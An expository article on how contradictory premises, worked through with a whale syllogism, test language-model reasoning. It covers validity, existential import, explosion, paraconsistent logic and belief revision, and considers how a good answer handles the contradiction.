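# Contradictory premises as a test of language-model reasoning

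## Validity, soundness and consistency in the whale example

Some tests of reasoning give a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, a few statements that cannot all be true and ask what follows from them. These statements usually appear in an argument that otherwise looks fine. Researchers use such tests to find out whether the model detects the contradiction and whether it reports it to the user. Judging the replies requires some elementary logic, because an argument can fail in several ways that look similar.

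### The terms

A premise is a statement that an argument starts from, and the conclusion is the statement it arrives at. In "It is raining, so the street is wet", the premise is "It is raining" and the conclusion is "the street is wet".

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and one conclusion, built from three terms. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses the textbook case: all humans are mortal; Socrates is human; therefore Socrates is mortal. "Human" is the middle term, which appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. Classical syllogisms allow four kinds of statement about two classes, A and B: every A is a B, no A is a B, at least one A is a B, and at least one A is not a B. With four kinds of statement for each premise and four ways of arranging the terms, there are 64 possible pairs of premises, of which only 27 yield a conclusion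 linking the two outer terms. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *Theories of the Syllogism*, note that this count assumes that all three classes have members. One of the whale cases below depends on that assumption.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. The Socrates argument is valid. So is "All cats are green; Tom is a cat; so Tom is green", because validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The Socrates argument is therefore sound, but the cat argument is not, because its first premise is false.

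A set of statements, such as the premises of an argument, is consistent if all of them could be true together, in the actual world or another possible one. Otherwise, the set is inconsistent. For example, "Tom is a cat" is consistent with "Tom is green" but not with "Tom is not a cat".

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird explain that a conclusion follows from some premises if adding its negation to them produces an inconsistent set. Adding "Socrates is not mortal" to the two premises about Socrates makes the set inconsistent, so "Socrates is mortal" follows from those premises. Conversely, a set of premises is inconsistent exactly when some of them entail that another is false. A reasoner who could judge the validity of every argument would therefore have all the logic needed to find every contradiction. Only experiments can show whether a language model that judges validity well also finds contradictions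 without being prompted to.

### Four versions of one argument

**Version (a): a false premise.** All mammals live on land; whales are mammals; so whales live on land.

The argument is valid because if all mammals live on land and all whales are mammals, then all whales must live on land. It is unsound because the first premise is false, with whales as a counterexample. The premises are still consistent, since both would be true in a world where every mammal, including whales, lived on land. Such a world is easy to imagine, given that the distant ancestors of whales were land animals.

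**Version (b): an apparent contradiction.** Keep both premises and add "No whale lives on land".

Most readers will say that the three premises now contradict each other, since the first two imply that all whales live on land. In modern logic they don't. Modern logic reads "All whales are mammals" as a conditional about everything there is: for any thing $x$, if $x$ is a whale, then $x$ is a mammal. Writing $M$ for "is a mammal", $W$ for "is a whale" and $L$ for "lives on land", the three premises are

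$$\forall x\,(Mx \to Lx), \qquad \forall x\,(Wx \to Mx), \qquad \forall x\,(Wx \to \neg Lx).$$

If there are no whales, the "if" part of the second and third formulas never applies to anything, so both are true by default, or "vacuously true". If every mammal also lives on land, the first formula is true too. All three premises can therefore be true together, which makes them consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition* gives a parallel example in which "all unicorns have horns" and "no unicorns have horns" both count as true in contemporary logic.

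"Some whale does not live on land" would have contradicted "All whales live on land". It is the negation of that sentence, and it implies that at least one whale exists. On the modern reading, "No whale lives on land" does not imply this, although it sounds stronger. The three premises of version (b) entail the false conclusion that there are no whales, because any whale would have to both live on land and not live on land.

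**Version (c): a real contradiction.** Add one more premise, "Moby is a whale". The full set is now:

- P1: All mammals live on land.
- P2: All whales are mammals.
- P3: No whale lives on land.
- P4: Moby is a whale.

Without P4, the other three premises could all be true in a world with no whales. P4 and P2 together imply that Moby is a mammal, and P1 then implies that Moby lives on land. But P4 and P3 imply that Moby does not live on land. No possible world contains an animal that both lives on land and does not, so the set is inconsistent. No two of the four premises contradict each other, and the contradiction appears only after a few steps of inference.

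All four premises are needed for it. Take any one away and the remaining three can be true together:

| Premise removed | A situation in which the other three are true |
|---|---|
| P1 | The actual one: whales are mammals, none of them lives on land, and Moby is a whale. |
| P2 | Whales are fish. Every mammal lives on land, and Moby swims in the sea. |
| P3 | Whales are land mammals, Moby included, as in version (a). |
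| P4 | There are no whales, as in version (b). |

Logic alone treats these four repairs as equals. Anyone who prefers to give up P1 does so because of what they know about whales.

**Version (d): true statements, bad argument.** All mammals breathe air; whales breathe air; so whales are mammals.

Version (d) is invalid even though its premises and conclusion are all true. The premises place both mammals and whales in the class of air-breathers but don't establish how the two groups relate to each other. The quickest way to see the fault is to keep the form and change the content until true premises lead to a false conclusion, which is how Aristotle rejected invalid syllogisms. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) give an example in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*: all insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; therefore mice are insects. Version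 (d) has the same form, so its conclusion, though true, does not follow from its premises.

### Existential import

The difference between versions (b) and (c) depends on whether "all whales" implies that whales exist. Logicians say that a statement has existential import if it can be true only when its subject class has at least one member.

Traditional logic, which descends from Aristotle, gives existential import to "all" statements. Parsons, in *Some Things that are Right with the Traditional Square of Opposition*, states the rule that if every P is Q, then there must be Ps. On that reading, P2 implies that at least one whale exists, so version (b) is contradictory even without the premise about Moby. The modern reading, which goes back to George Boole in the nineteenth century, drops this implication.

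Ordinary English does not settle whether "All whales are mammals" implies that whales exist. If someone says it, listeners would normally assume the speaker thinks there are whales. But Khemlani and Johnson-Laird point out that "All deserters will be shot" can be true even if there are no deserters.

Language models also differ in which reading they follow. *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests them on this difference. Traditional logic recognises 24 valid forms of syllogism, but modern logic rejects nine of these because they depend on existential import. For example, one of the nine forms takes the premises "all mammals breathe air" and "all whales are mammals" and concludes that "some whales breathe air". The conclusion implies that whales exist, but on the modern reading neither premise does. The researchers filled the 24 forms with 200 sets of terms, half of them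 with an empty subject class, in both Chinese and English, which produced 9,600 syllogisms. They scored each model's verdicts by both the traditional and modern standards.

OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the modern standard on 100% of items in both languages, whether or not the subject class had members. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B followed the traditional standard more closely, scoring about 99% by that standard and 63% by the modern one in English. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview switched between the two standards. In English, it scored 99% by the modern standard when the subject class had members and 64% when the class was empty.

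Every item in the set is valid by the traditional standard, so a model that always answered "valid" would score 100% on that standard and 62.5% (15 out of 24) on the modern one. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, has exactly those scores in English. A result like Llama's could therefore come from an Aristotelian reading of "all" or from a habit of answering "valid". The same Llama model accepted fewer than half of the valid arguments in the test by Poddar and colleagues, which is some evidence against the habit, although the items and prompts there were different. GPT-5's result does not have this ambiguity, because it accepted the 15 forms that are valid by the modern standard and rejected the other nine.

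Suppose a test writer takes version (b) for a contradiction and marks a reply as correct only if it reports one. A model that reads "all" in the modern way may answer that the premises are compatible and imply that there are no whales. That answer is logically correct but would be marked wrong. Zang and colleagues make the same complaint about existing collections of syllogisms, which generally assume the traditional reading without stating it, so a low score may reflect a different convention rather than weak reasoning.

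The author can partly defend the whale example, because everybody knows that whales exist, and version (b) contradicts that knowledge if the test lets the reader use it. The defence fails if the author replaces real words with invented ones, as researchers often do to stop a model from relying on background knowledge (Poddar and colleagues use "blargs", "zimons" and "glorps"). Nobody has any reason to think that glorps exist, and on the modern reading, "All blargs are zimons; all glorps are blargs; no glorp is a zimon" contains no contradiction.

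The problem is easy to fix. Psychologists who run syllogism experiments have often told their participants that individuals of all the relevant sorts exist, as Khemlani and Johnson-Laird report, or have written "All the artists are beekeepers", where "the" implies that there are some artists. P4 establishes existence within the item by naming a whale. With P4, the premises are inconsistent on both readings, so it doesn't matter which one the author intended.

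### Where the whale syllogism comes from

Version (a) closely resembles a stock example in the psychology of reasoning. De Neys, in *Dual Processing in Reasoning* (2006), illustrates a conflict between logic and belief with "All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales can walk." Macchi, Poli and colleagues (2019), in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, give nearly the same syllogism and credit it to a 2016 work by Ball and Stupple. Poddar and colleagues use it in their study of language models. A paper on research methods in ecology, *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?*, also uses it and explains that the conclusion follows although one premise is false.

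It is unclear how much older the example is. De Neys took the eight syllogisms in his experiment from Markovits and Nantel's *The belief-bias effect in the production and evaluation of logical conclusions* (1989), but he presents the whale example as an illustration and does not say that it was among them.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. To study it, psychologists wanted a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) measured the bias in three experiments, reported in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. Version (d) also has a counterpart in this literature, usually about roses, flowers and water. The whale example adds P3 and P4, which do not come from that literature, to create the contradiction, and it replaces "can walk" with "live on land".

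### Two faults under one word

De Neys's instructions asked participants to assume that the premises were true and to accept a conclusion only if it followed from them. For version (a), anyone can do that. You picture whales on land, you see that the conclusion follows, and you keep your knowledge of real whales out of it. For version (c), nobody can, because there is no situation to picture. (Classical logic does still give a verdict, and an odd one: by a rule called explosion, every statement whatever follows from a contradiction.)

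Versions (a) and (c) are both unsound. An inconsistent set of premises always contains at least one false premise, so no argument from such a set can be sound. In both versions the false premise is P1. A reader needs some knowledge of zoology to find the fault in version (a), but could find the inconsistency in version (c) without ever having heard of whales, even if every noun were replaced with a nonsense word.

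So the two faults need different answers. Someone can answer version (a) by saying that the conclusion follows from the premises but P1 is untrue, or can accept P1 for the sake of argument and carry on. The answer to version (c) should be that P1 to P4 cannot all be true, whatever one believes about whales. If a model answers version (c) with "P1 is false, because whales live in the sea", it is correct about P1 but may not have detected that the premises conflict.

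## What logic permits when premises conflict

A person given only P1 to P4 and asked whether Moby lives on land will probably answer "yes" or "no". In classical logic, the system in most textbooks, both answers follow from the premises. So does any unrelated statement, such as "the moon is cheese", which can be proved in five lines.

### The proof of explosion

| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
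|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moby is a mammal. | P2 and P4 |
| 2 | Moby lives on land. | P1 and line 1 |
| 3 | Moby does not live on land. | P3 and P4 |
| 4 | Moby lives on land or the moon is cheese. | Line 2 |
| 5 | The moon is cheese. | Lines 3 and 4 |

Line 4 looks odd but is valid, because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is true. Line 5 uses a rule called disjunctive syllogism, which lets you conclude B from "A or B" and "not A". People rely on it all the time. If your keys are in your coat or your bag, and they aren't in your coat, you look in your bag.

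Any other statement could replace the one about the moon in line 4 and be derived in line 5, which is why logicians call the result explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the argument to William of Soissons, a twelfth-century logician, and notes that nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed its conclusion. Explosion became orthodox only when Boole, Frege, Russell and others gave logic a mathematical form.

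The same result follows from the definition of validity, without a derivation. An argument is invalid only if its premises could all be true while its conclusion is false. P1 to P4 can't all be true, so the argument from them to "the moon is made of cheese" is valid.

For the question "Does Moby live on land?", lines 1 and 2 give a valid argument for "yes", and line 3 gives a valid argument for "no". The two arguments can't both be sound, because their conclusions contradict each other. The argument about the moon can't be sound, because it depends on all four premises and at least one of them is false. A test that checked only whether a conclusion follows from P1 to P4 would count every conclusion as correct.

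Many philosophers find it hard to accept explosion, the principle that contradictory premises entail every statement, because people often hold inconsistent beliefs and plainly shouldn't believe everything as a result. In *A normative argument against explosion*, Pinder develops this objection into a proof. Pinder assumes that anyone whose beliefs entail a statement has at least some reason to believe it, even if other evidence outweighs that reason. If explosion holds, people with inconsistent beliefs then have some reason to believe everything. But there are things they have no reason to believe, so Pinder concludes that explosion is wrong.

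Sgaravatti (2025), in *Explosion and Reasoning*, replies that such reasons, if they exist, are "inert", meaning that nobody can use them to gain any real support for a belief. In the proof about the moon, a reasoner needs both line 2 and line 3 to reach line 5, and anyone who sees those two lines together has an excellent reason to doubt the premises. On this view, explosion describes which conclusions follow from which premises but doesn't settle what anyone should believe.

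That reply works well for four short premises, but less well for a computer program that holds thousands of statements and may use two conflicting ones without comparing them.

### Paraconsistent logic

A logic is paraconsistent if it does not let every statement follow from a contradiction. Databases are one reason to develop such logics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, data-entry mistakes and multiple sources often make stored information inconsistent, and no general algorithm can find every contradiction. Under classical logic, one hidden conflict could produce a spurious answer to any query. Scientific theories are another reason. Bohr's theory of the atom had electrons orbiting without radiating energy, but it also included Maxwell's equations, which implied that they must radiate. Physicists still drew useful conclusions from the theory without inferring every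 statement from it.

One of the simplest paraconsistent logics is LP, which Graham Priest presented in 1979. It has three truth values: true only, false only, and both true and false. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves "both" alone. "Or" takes the better of its two parts, with "both" ranking between the other two values. Write A for "Moby lives on land" and C for "The moon is cheese":

| Value of A | Not A | A or C, if C is true only | A or C, if C is both | A or C, if C is false only |
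|---|---|---|---|---|
| True only | False only | True only | True only | True only |
| Both | Both | True only | Both | Both |
| False only | True only | True only | Both | False only |

An argument is valid in LP if it never leads from premises that are all at least partly true (true only, or both true and false) to a conclusion that is false only. Suppose A is both true and false, and C is false only. Then "not A" and "A or C", the two statements that line 5 relies on, are each both true and false, but the conclusion, C, is false only. Disjunctive syllogism is therefore invalid in LP and line 5 fails, while the step from line 2 to line 4 is still valid.

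A person can use LP without believing that Moby both lives on land and doesn't. The logician Nuel Belnap thought of truth values as a record of what a computer has been told. "Both" then means that the computer has been told a statement and its denial. A fourth value, "neither", means that it has been told nothing about the statement. The four-valued version also blocks line 5, because the computer has conflicting information about Moby's home and none about the moon.

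A serious drawback of LP, though, is that it also invalidates modus ponens (or detachment), the ordinary step from "if A then B" and A to B. LP treats "if A then B" as "not A or B", which makes modus ponens another form of disjunctive syllogism, so it fails for the same reason. Suppose "Moby is a whale" is both true and false. Then "If Moby is a whale, Moby is a mammal" is at least partly true even if "Moby is a mammal" is false and not true, so line 1 no longer follows. Lines 2 and 3 fail as well. If the premises use this kind of "if", as the formulas for P1 to P3 do, LP blocks the conclusion about cheese but also leaves no way to derive where Moby lives.

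The logician Beall describes this as a longstanding and very common objection: theoretical work depends on detachment, so a logic without it is implausible unless its defenders can explain how that work continues. One answer is to add a stronger "if", such as the conditional in relevant logics. It obeys modus ponens, and "if A then B" is a logical truth only when A and B share some content. With that conditional in P1 to P3, lines 1 to 3 follow and line 5 still does not. Moby then both lives on land and does not, but the contradiction is confined to the question of where Moby lives.

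Another answer, from the Belgian logician Diderik Batens, is to keep disjunctive syllogism except where a contradiction makes it unreliable. His adaptive logics treat information as consistent until a contradiction appears, then withdraw the conclusions that depended on that assumption. A reasoner who had reached line 5 would have to withdraw it after discovering the conflict about Moby. The inference about the keys would stand, because nothing contradictory is known about the coat.

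### Reasoning from consistent parts

One can also keep classical logic but restrict which premises can be used together. Sgaravatti recounts an exchange in which Wittgenstein proposed that people shouldn't draw conclusions from a contradiction. Alan Turing objected that they could get any conclusion they liked without going through the contradiction.

The whale premises show that Turing was right. P1, P2 and P3 are consistent, and together they imply that there are no whales. So they also imply "If Moby is a whale, then the moon is cheese", which is true by default when Moby isn't a whale. With P4 added, the premises imply that the moon is cheese, though no step states a contradiction. Sgaravatti suggests a rule that would have survived the objection, under which inconsistent premises support only the conclusions that follow from some consistent subset of them.

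Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor had worked out a system of this kind in 1970. They used maximal consistent subsets, which are consistent sets of premises that would become inconsistent if any omitted premise were put back. If we add an unrelated fifth premise, P5 ("Rex is a brown dog"), there are four maximal consistent subsets. Each leaves out one of P1 to P4 and keeps P5.

| Premise dropped | Does Moby live on land? | Is Moby a mammal? | Is at least one dog brown? |
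|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| P2 | No | No | Yes |
| P3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| P4 | No answer | No answer | Yes |

The "no" in the third column may be surprising. Without P2, nothing links whales to mammals, but every mammal still lives on land (P1) and Moby doesn't (P3), so Moby can't be a mammal. The last row exists only on the modern reading of "all", because P1 to P3 already conflict on the traditional one.

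The subsets lead to different conclusions about Moby, so the method needs a rule for which conclusions to accept. A permissive rule accepts whatever follows from at least one subset. It allows both "Moby lives on land" and "Moby does not live on land", but not the two joined by "and", because no consistent subset implies that. A strict rule accepts only what follows from every subset. It allows neither claim about Moby, but it does allow "at least one dog is brown". Neither rule allows the conclusion that the moon is cheese.

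*A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations* (Batens, 2003) lists five such rules, including these two. Another, the "Argued" rule, accepts a statement if some subset supports it and none supports its negation. This rule gives no conclusion about where Moby lives, because the subsets support conflicting answers. It does accept "Some mammal lives on land", because the subset without P3 supports that statement and no other subset supports its negation.

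The main objection to this method is that two texts with exactly the same content can give different answers, depending on how the premises are divided into sentences. As the premises stand, two subsets support "no" and one supports "yes", so a majority count gives "no". If P1 and P2 become one sentence, "All mammals live on land and all whales are mammals", they must be kept or dropped together, and the count is tied at one each. The strict rule has the same problem. If P4 and P5 become "Moby is a whale and Rex is a brown dog", dropping that sentence also removes the information about Rex, and the strict rule no longer supports any conclusion about brown dogs.

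Its defenders can reply that the division into sentences indicates which claims stand on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives an example. Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. Their beliefs have the same logical consequences. But when both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob expects her not to.

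That reply is fair for beliefs that people have reached separately, but it is weaker for a test item, whose author may have split the text into sentences only to make it readable.

A better way to choose between the subsets is to rank the premises by reliability. Roos (2024), in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, draws conclusions from the preferred maximal consistent subsets and notes that Gerhard Brewka's "Preferred Subtheories" does much the same. When premises produce a contradiction, Roos removes the least reliable of them. If several tie for least reliable, he considers each in turn. With no information about the reliability of P1 to P4, all four tie, so the answers are the same as those in the table.

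### Belief revision and the choice of P1

Belief revision is the study of how someone should change their beliefs when a conflict forces them to. Its standard theory, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who introduced it in their 1985 paper *On the logic of theory change*.

The theory represents what someone believes as a set of statements $K$ that contains all its own logical consequences. Giving up a statement $p$ takes more than deleting it, because the remaining beliefs may still imply it. The procedure is to find the largest subsets of $K$ that do not imply $p$, choose the best of them, and keep only what the chosen ones have in common. In symbols,

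$$K \div p = \bigcap \gamma(K \perp p),$$

where $K \perp p$ is the collection of those largest subsets and $\gamma$ is the function that picks the best. To accept a new statement $p$, the believer first gives up "not $p$" in this way and then adds $p$.

This is difficult to apply to P1 to P4 because classical logic is explosive, so a set that contains the four premises and all their consequences contains every sentence in the language. Contradictory premises about income tax would produce the same set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is only one inconsistent belief set, and once a believer has reached it, there is no way to tell from the set which statements caused the contradiction.

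The usual reply is to work with a belief base, which contains only the statements someone holds independently, not those that merely follow from them. The base of P1 to P5 differs from an inconsistent base about income tax, and it can be repaired by removing just enough statements to make it consistent. This leaves one of the four maximal consistent subsets in the table above. If the believer judges one of them best, it becomes the new base. If the believer can't choose and keeps just what all four share, only P5, the statement about the dog, remains.

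Revision on belief bases also avoids Recovery, the most debated feature of the original theory. This principle requires that someone who gives up a belief and later regains it should also regain every belief lost with it. Suppose you read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discover the book is a novel, so you stop believing she had any children. A reliable source later tells you she did have a child. Recovery would bring back both the son and the daughter, although your only source for them was the novel.

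None of this determines which premise to drop. Peter Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are for explanation and inquiry, and giving up the least useful first. He called this ranking epistemic entrenchment. It generally favours laws of nature over single facts. Applied carelessly to the whale premises, it would wrongly drop P4, a fact about one animal, and keep P1 because it has the form of a law.

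Outside knowledge corrects this, because most readers already know that whales exist, are mammals and don't live on land. These facts imply that P1 is false, whether or not anyone has heard of Moby. Dropping P4 no longer removes the conflict, because P1, P2 and P3 still imply that there are no whales. The only maximal subset of P1 to P4 consistent with these facts is P2, P3 and P4. Although P1 has the form of a law, it explains nothing because it is false.

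The original theory doesn't always reach that result, because it gives priority to new information, a principle called Success. Someone who believed P2, P3 and P4, and then heard P1, would have to accept P1 and give up one of the others. This would be a strange policy for a reasoning test, since the order of the sentences would decide which premise was kept. Later versions drop the principle. In one, semi-revision, the believer adds the new statement and then restores consistency by giving up either that statement or some older ones, whichever have less value.

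### Proof by contradiction

Mathematicians deliberately derive contradictions to reject an assumption. Rescher's *Reductio ad Absurdum*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that an assumption is false if it leads to a contradiction when combined with facts already established. A proof by contradiction can share its first three lines with the proof about the moon, but after line 3 it returns to the premises to reject one instead of drawing further conclusions.

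If P2, P3 and P4 are established facts, the contradiction refutes P1. Moby is a mammal that does not live on land, so not all mammals live on land. Even intuitionists, who refuse to infer that something exists merely because its non-existence would be absurd, should accept this proof, because it gives a specific counterexample, Moby.

But the same reasoning works against each of the other premises:

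- P1, P3 and P4 imply that some whale is not a mammal, so P2 is false.
- P1, P2 and P4 imply that some whale lives on land, so P3 is false.
- P1, P2 and P3 imply that Moby is not a whale, so P4 is false.

All four proofs are valid, and this is the main objection to using proof by contradiction here. The method requires treating some premises as established and others as open to rejection, but a bare list of premises doesn't show which are which. Pinder's argument against explosion has the same problem, since it is itself a proof by contradiction and philosophers disagree about what it refutes. Pinder rejects explosion. According to Sgaravatti, Steinberger's *Explosion and the normativity of logic* (2016) instead rejects the claim that there are some statements that a person with inconsistent beliefs has no reason at all to believe. Sgaravatti sees no good grounds for accepting both that claim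 and the principle that people have some reason to believe whatever their beliefs entail.

A reasoner can meet the objection in two ways. It can reject P1 and state that it is relying on outside knowledge to do so. Or it can draw the weaker conclusion that at least one of P1 to P4 is false, which requires neither ranking the premises nor knowing any zoology.

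## What a good answer looks like

A model that has found the contradiction in P1 to P4 can report it and stop, or go on to give some kind of answer about Moby. The best choice depends on what the user asked for.

### Seven possible responses

Suppose a user gives four premises: all mammals live on land (P1), all whales are mammals (P2), no whale lives on land (P3), and Moby is a whale (P4). The user then adds an unrelated premise, that Rex is a brown dog (P5), and asks whether Moby lives on land.

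| Response | Example | What the user gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the conflict and stop | "P1 to P4 can't all be true, so I can't answer." | A correct warning and no risk of a wrong conclusion | No answer to anything, including questions that the conflict doesn't affect |
| Name it and answer for each repair | "They conflict. Without P3, yes. Without P1 or P2, no. Without P4, the rest don't settle it." | Every possible answer, with its condition | Length, and the user still has to choose |
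| Answer only what doesn't depend on it | "P1 to P4 conflict about Moby, but at least one dog is brown." | The part of the material that is still usable | Nothing about Moby |
| Choose a repair and say so | "They conflict. I'm treating P1 as the mistake, so no." | One answer, and the means to reject it | The model may discard the statement that the user cared about |
| Ask the user | "P1 to P4 conflict. Is one of them a mistake?" | A repair by the person who knows what they meant | A delay, and no help if the user doesn't know either |
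| Report what the premises entail | "In classical logic both 'yes' and 'no' follow, and so does everything else." | An exact answer to a question about logic | Little use to anyone who wanted to know about Moby |
| Conclude silently | "Yes." | A short answer | The user can't tell that the premises support "no" just as well |

Flagging means telling the user which premises conflict. Abstention means declining to give a yes-or-no conclusion. A model can do either without the other. If it replies "I can't tell", it abstains without flagging. If it names the conflict, treats P1 as the mistake and answers "no", it flags without abstaining.

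The most complete response gives a separate answer for each repair. This takes only a few sentences for four short premises, but it is impractical for longer texts. P1 to P4 have four minimal repairs, so a text with ten unrelated contradictions of the same kind would have $4^{10}$ combinations of repairs, more than a million.

When a long text contains a contradiction, it is usually better to answer the questions that the contradiction doesn't affect. In *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies*, Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto give an example from *Robinson Crusoe*. Crusoe pulls off his clothes, swims out to his wrecked ship and then fills his pockets with biscuit. If a reader asks what food he found on board, the model can answer "biscuit" without mentioning the problem with the pockets. If a copy editor asks for mistakes in the chapter, the model should mention it. A model can therefore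 leave a contradiction unmentioned when every reasonable way of resolving it gives the same answer and the user isn't interested in the contradiction itself. Neither condition holds for the question about Moby.

Asking works only if somebody can reply. A program that summarises thousands of documents overnight has nobody to ask, so it has to either choose a repair and record the choice or leave the question open.

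### The whale question under four requests

Now suppose the user presents P1 to P4 as an argument for the conclusion "Moby lives on land".

If the request is "Is this argument valid?", a good reply would be: "Yes. If all four premises were true, Moby would have to live on land. But the premises contradict each other, so the opposite conclusion also follows from them, and neither argument shows where Moby lives." A logician would need only the "yes", but most other people would take that alone as approval of the argument, so the reply also explains the contradiction. P3 doesn't make the argument invalid, because conventional logic never requires anyone to withdraw a valid conclusion, even a false one. Johnson-Laird, Khemlani and Goodwin (2015), in *Logic, probability, and human reasoning*, report that many cognitive scientists see this as a reason to doubt that people reason by conventional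 logic.

"Is it sound?" has a simpler answer: "No, because a sound argument needs true premises, and these can't all be true. P1, P2 and P4 imply that Moby lives on land, while P3 and P4 imply that it doesn't. P1 is the false one, because whales are mammals that live in water." The last sentence of that answer is optional.

"Where does Moby live?" is a question about the world, so the model may use what it knows and answer, "In the sea, assuming Moby is an ordinary whale. Your premises conflict, and I would drop P1, because not all mammals live on land." Here the model chooses a repair and states it. Four conditional answers would not suit someone who wants to know where the whale lives.

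The fourth request, "Using only these premises, does Moby live on land?", excludes outside knowledge. A good reply is: "The premises support both answers, so they can't settle it. P1, P2 and P4 imply that Moby lives on land, and P3 and P4 imply that it doesn't. If you drop P3, the answer is yes; if you drop P1 or P2, it is no; and if you drop P4, nothing follows about Moby." A flat "no" would be zoologically correct, but the model could prefer it only by using the knowledge that the user excluded.

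### When a premise is merely false

Version (a) had only the first two premises, that all mammals live on land and that whales are mammals. If a user writes "Suppose all mammals live on land. Where do whales live?", the right answer is "On land". The user chose the supposition and probably knows it is false, so a novelist inventing a world or a teacher setting a logic exercise would gain nothing from a correction.

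The same premise needs a correction when the user seems to believe it. Someone who writes "Since all mammals live on land, how do whales get down to the sea to feed?" mistakenly believes that whales live on land, and a reply that reasons from the premise would reinforce that belief. Phrases such as "suppose", "in my story" or "for the sake of argument" usually show that the user is only supposing the premise. If they are missing, the model can answer within the supposition and add half a sentence about real whales.

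Putting "suppose" before P1 to P4 changes much less, because no situation makes all four true. The model should still report the contradiction, which a user attempting a proof by contradiction would want.

### What people do with inconsistent statements

Users may need a warning because experiments suggest that they don't reliably notice contradictions themselves. Johnson-Laird and colleagues propose that people check a description by trying to imagine one situation in which every statement in it is true. If the first situation they think of fits, they call the description consistent; otherwise, they have to look for another.

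One of their experiments used descriptions of objects. In an easy problem, a chair is saleable exactly when it is elegant, elegant exactly when it is stable, and saleable or stable, or both. The first situation that comes to mind, a chair with all three qualities, fits. In a harder problem, the chair is unsaleable exactly when it is inelegant, inelegant exactly when it is unstable, and again saleable or stable, or both. The two problems are logically equivalent, but the second brings to mind a chair with none of the qualities, which the last condition rules out. Participants were right 97% of the time when the first situation fitted and 39% when they had to find another. The researchers varied the position of the negatives, so the negative wording alone doesn't explain the gap. Anyone who gives up after the first situation raises a false alarm by reporting a conflict between consistent statements.

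People also miss real conflicts. Suppose exactly one of these statements is true: the tray is portable, or the tray is not both beautiful and heavy. The tray can't be portable and not beautiful, because both statements would then be true, yet that combination seems possible to many people. On six kinds of problem designed to make people either see a false conflict or miss a real one, participants were right 27% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 86% of the time on six kinds of control problem, and only 11 of the 459 participants went against this trend. The errors remained when the researchers replaced "or else" with an explicit statement that only one of the assertions was true.

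The researchers built these puzzles to be difficult, and P1 to P4 are probably easier. *Illusions in reasoning about consistency*, an earlier study by Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and colleagues, found that the task gets harder as the statements allow more possibilities. Johnson-Laird and colleagues also remark of the Crusoe example that nobody notices such a conflict when enough text separates the two details.

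Once people know about a conflict, they have to decide what to give up. In *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, Elio and Pelletier (1997) gave 120 students a general rule, a particular fact and a conclusion drawn from the two, and then contradicted the conclusion. In one problem, any ancient ruin with a force field has aliens called Pylons living in it. The tallest ruin has no Pylons, so it has no force field. The students then learned that it does have one. They had to accept this new information and choose one of three ways to reconcile it with what they had been told.

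Only 22% of the choices kept the rule and reversed the fact, while 38% rejected the rule and kept the fact, and 40% rejected the rule and marked the fact as uncertain. These figures somewhat exaggerate the preference for rejecting the rule, because two of the three options rejected it and random choice would have done so 67% of the time.

A later experiment with 35 students is better evidence, because one type of problem offered a single option on each side. For example, one problem gave the rule that if a photography club receives student fees and also charges dues, it admits non-students. The students then read about a club that did both but whose by-laws excluded non-students. On problems of this type, 82% of choices rejected the rule.

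For the whale premises, such a preference would favor keeping P4, the particular fact about Moby, over the three general statements. This reverses Gärdenfors's ranking, which tends to protect laws. But the preference doesn't identify P1 as the one to reject, because P2 and P3 are general too. Students in the experiment were also told which statement was new and certain, whereas none of the whale premises is labeled that way.

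A later theory comes closer to what most readers do with the whale. Johnson-Laird, Girotto and Legrenzi argue in *Reasoning from inconsistency to consistency* that when people meet an undeniable fact that conflicts with their beliefs, they first retract any statement that stands out as doubtful. Anyone who knows about whales would therefore retract P1 first.

People don't always choose between the rule and the fact. In another experiment, Elio and Pelletier gave 43 students problems written in letters and nonsense syllables, with an option to mark both the rule and the fact as uncertain. On problems like the one about the ruin, where the original conclusion was a denial ("it has no force field"), 44% chose that option, compared with 16% when the original conclusion was affirmative. No option got a majority on either type of problem.

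The students also tended to withdraw conclusions that had lost their support. In one problem, they were given "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A", and then told that B was false. Nothing contradicted C, but the students marked it as uncertain in 81% of their choices. This was sensible, because B was the only reason to believe C. It is a human version of answering only what doesn't depend on the conflict.

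Knowledge of the world can also stop people from drawing a conclusion that a formal rule would allow. If Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and she is not in Sweden, then by disjunctive syllogism she is in Stockholm. But anyone who knows that Stockholm is in Sweden can see that the premises contradict each other. *RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2025) cites three earlier studies in which participants typically refused to draw such conclusions.

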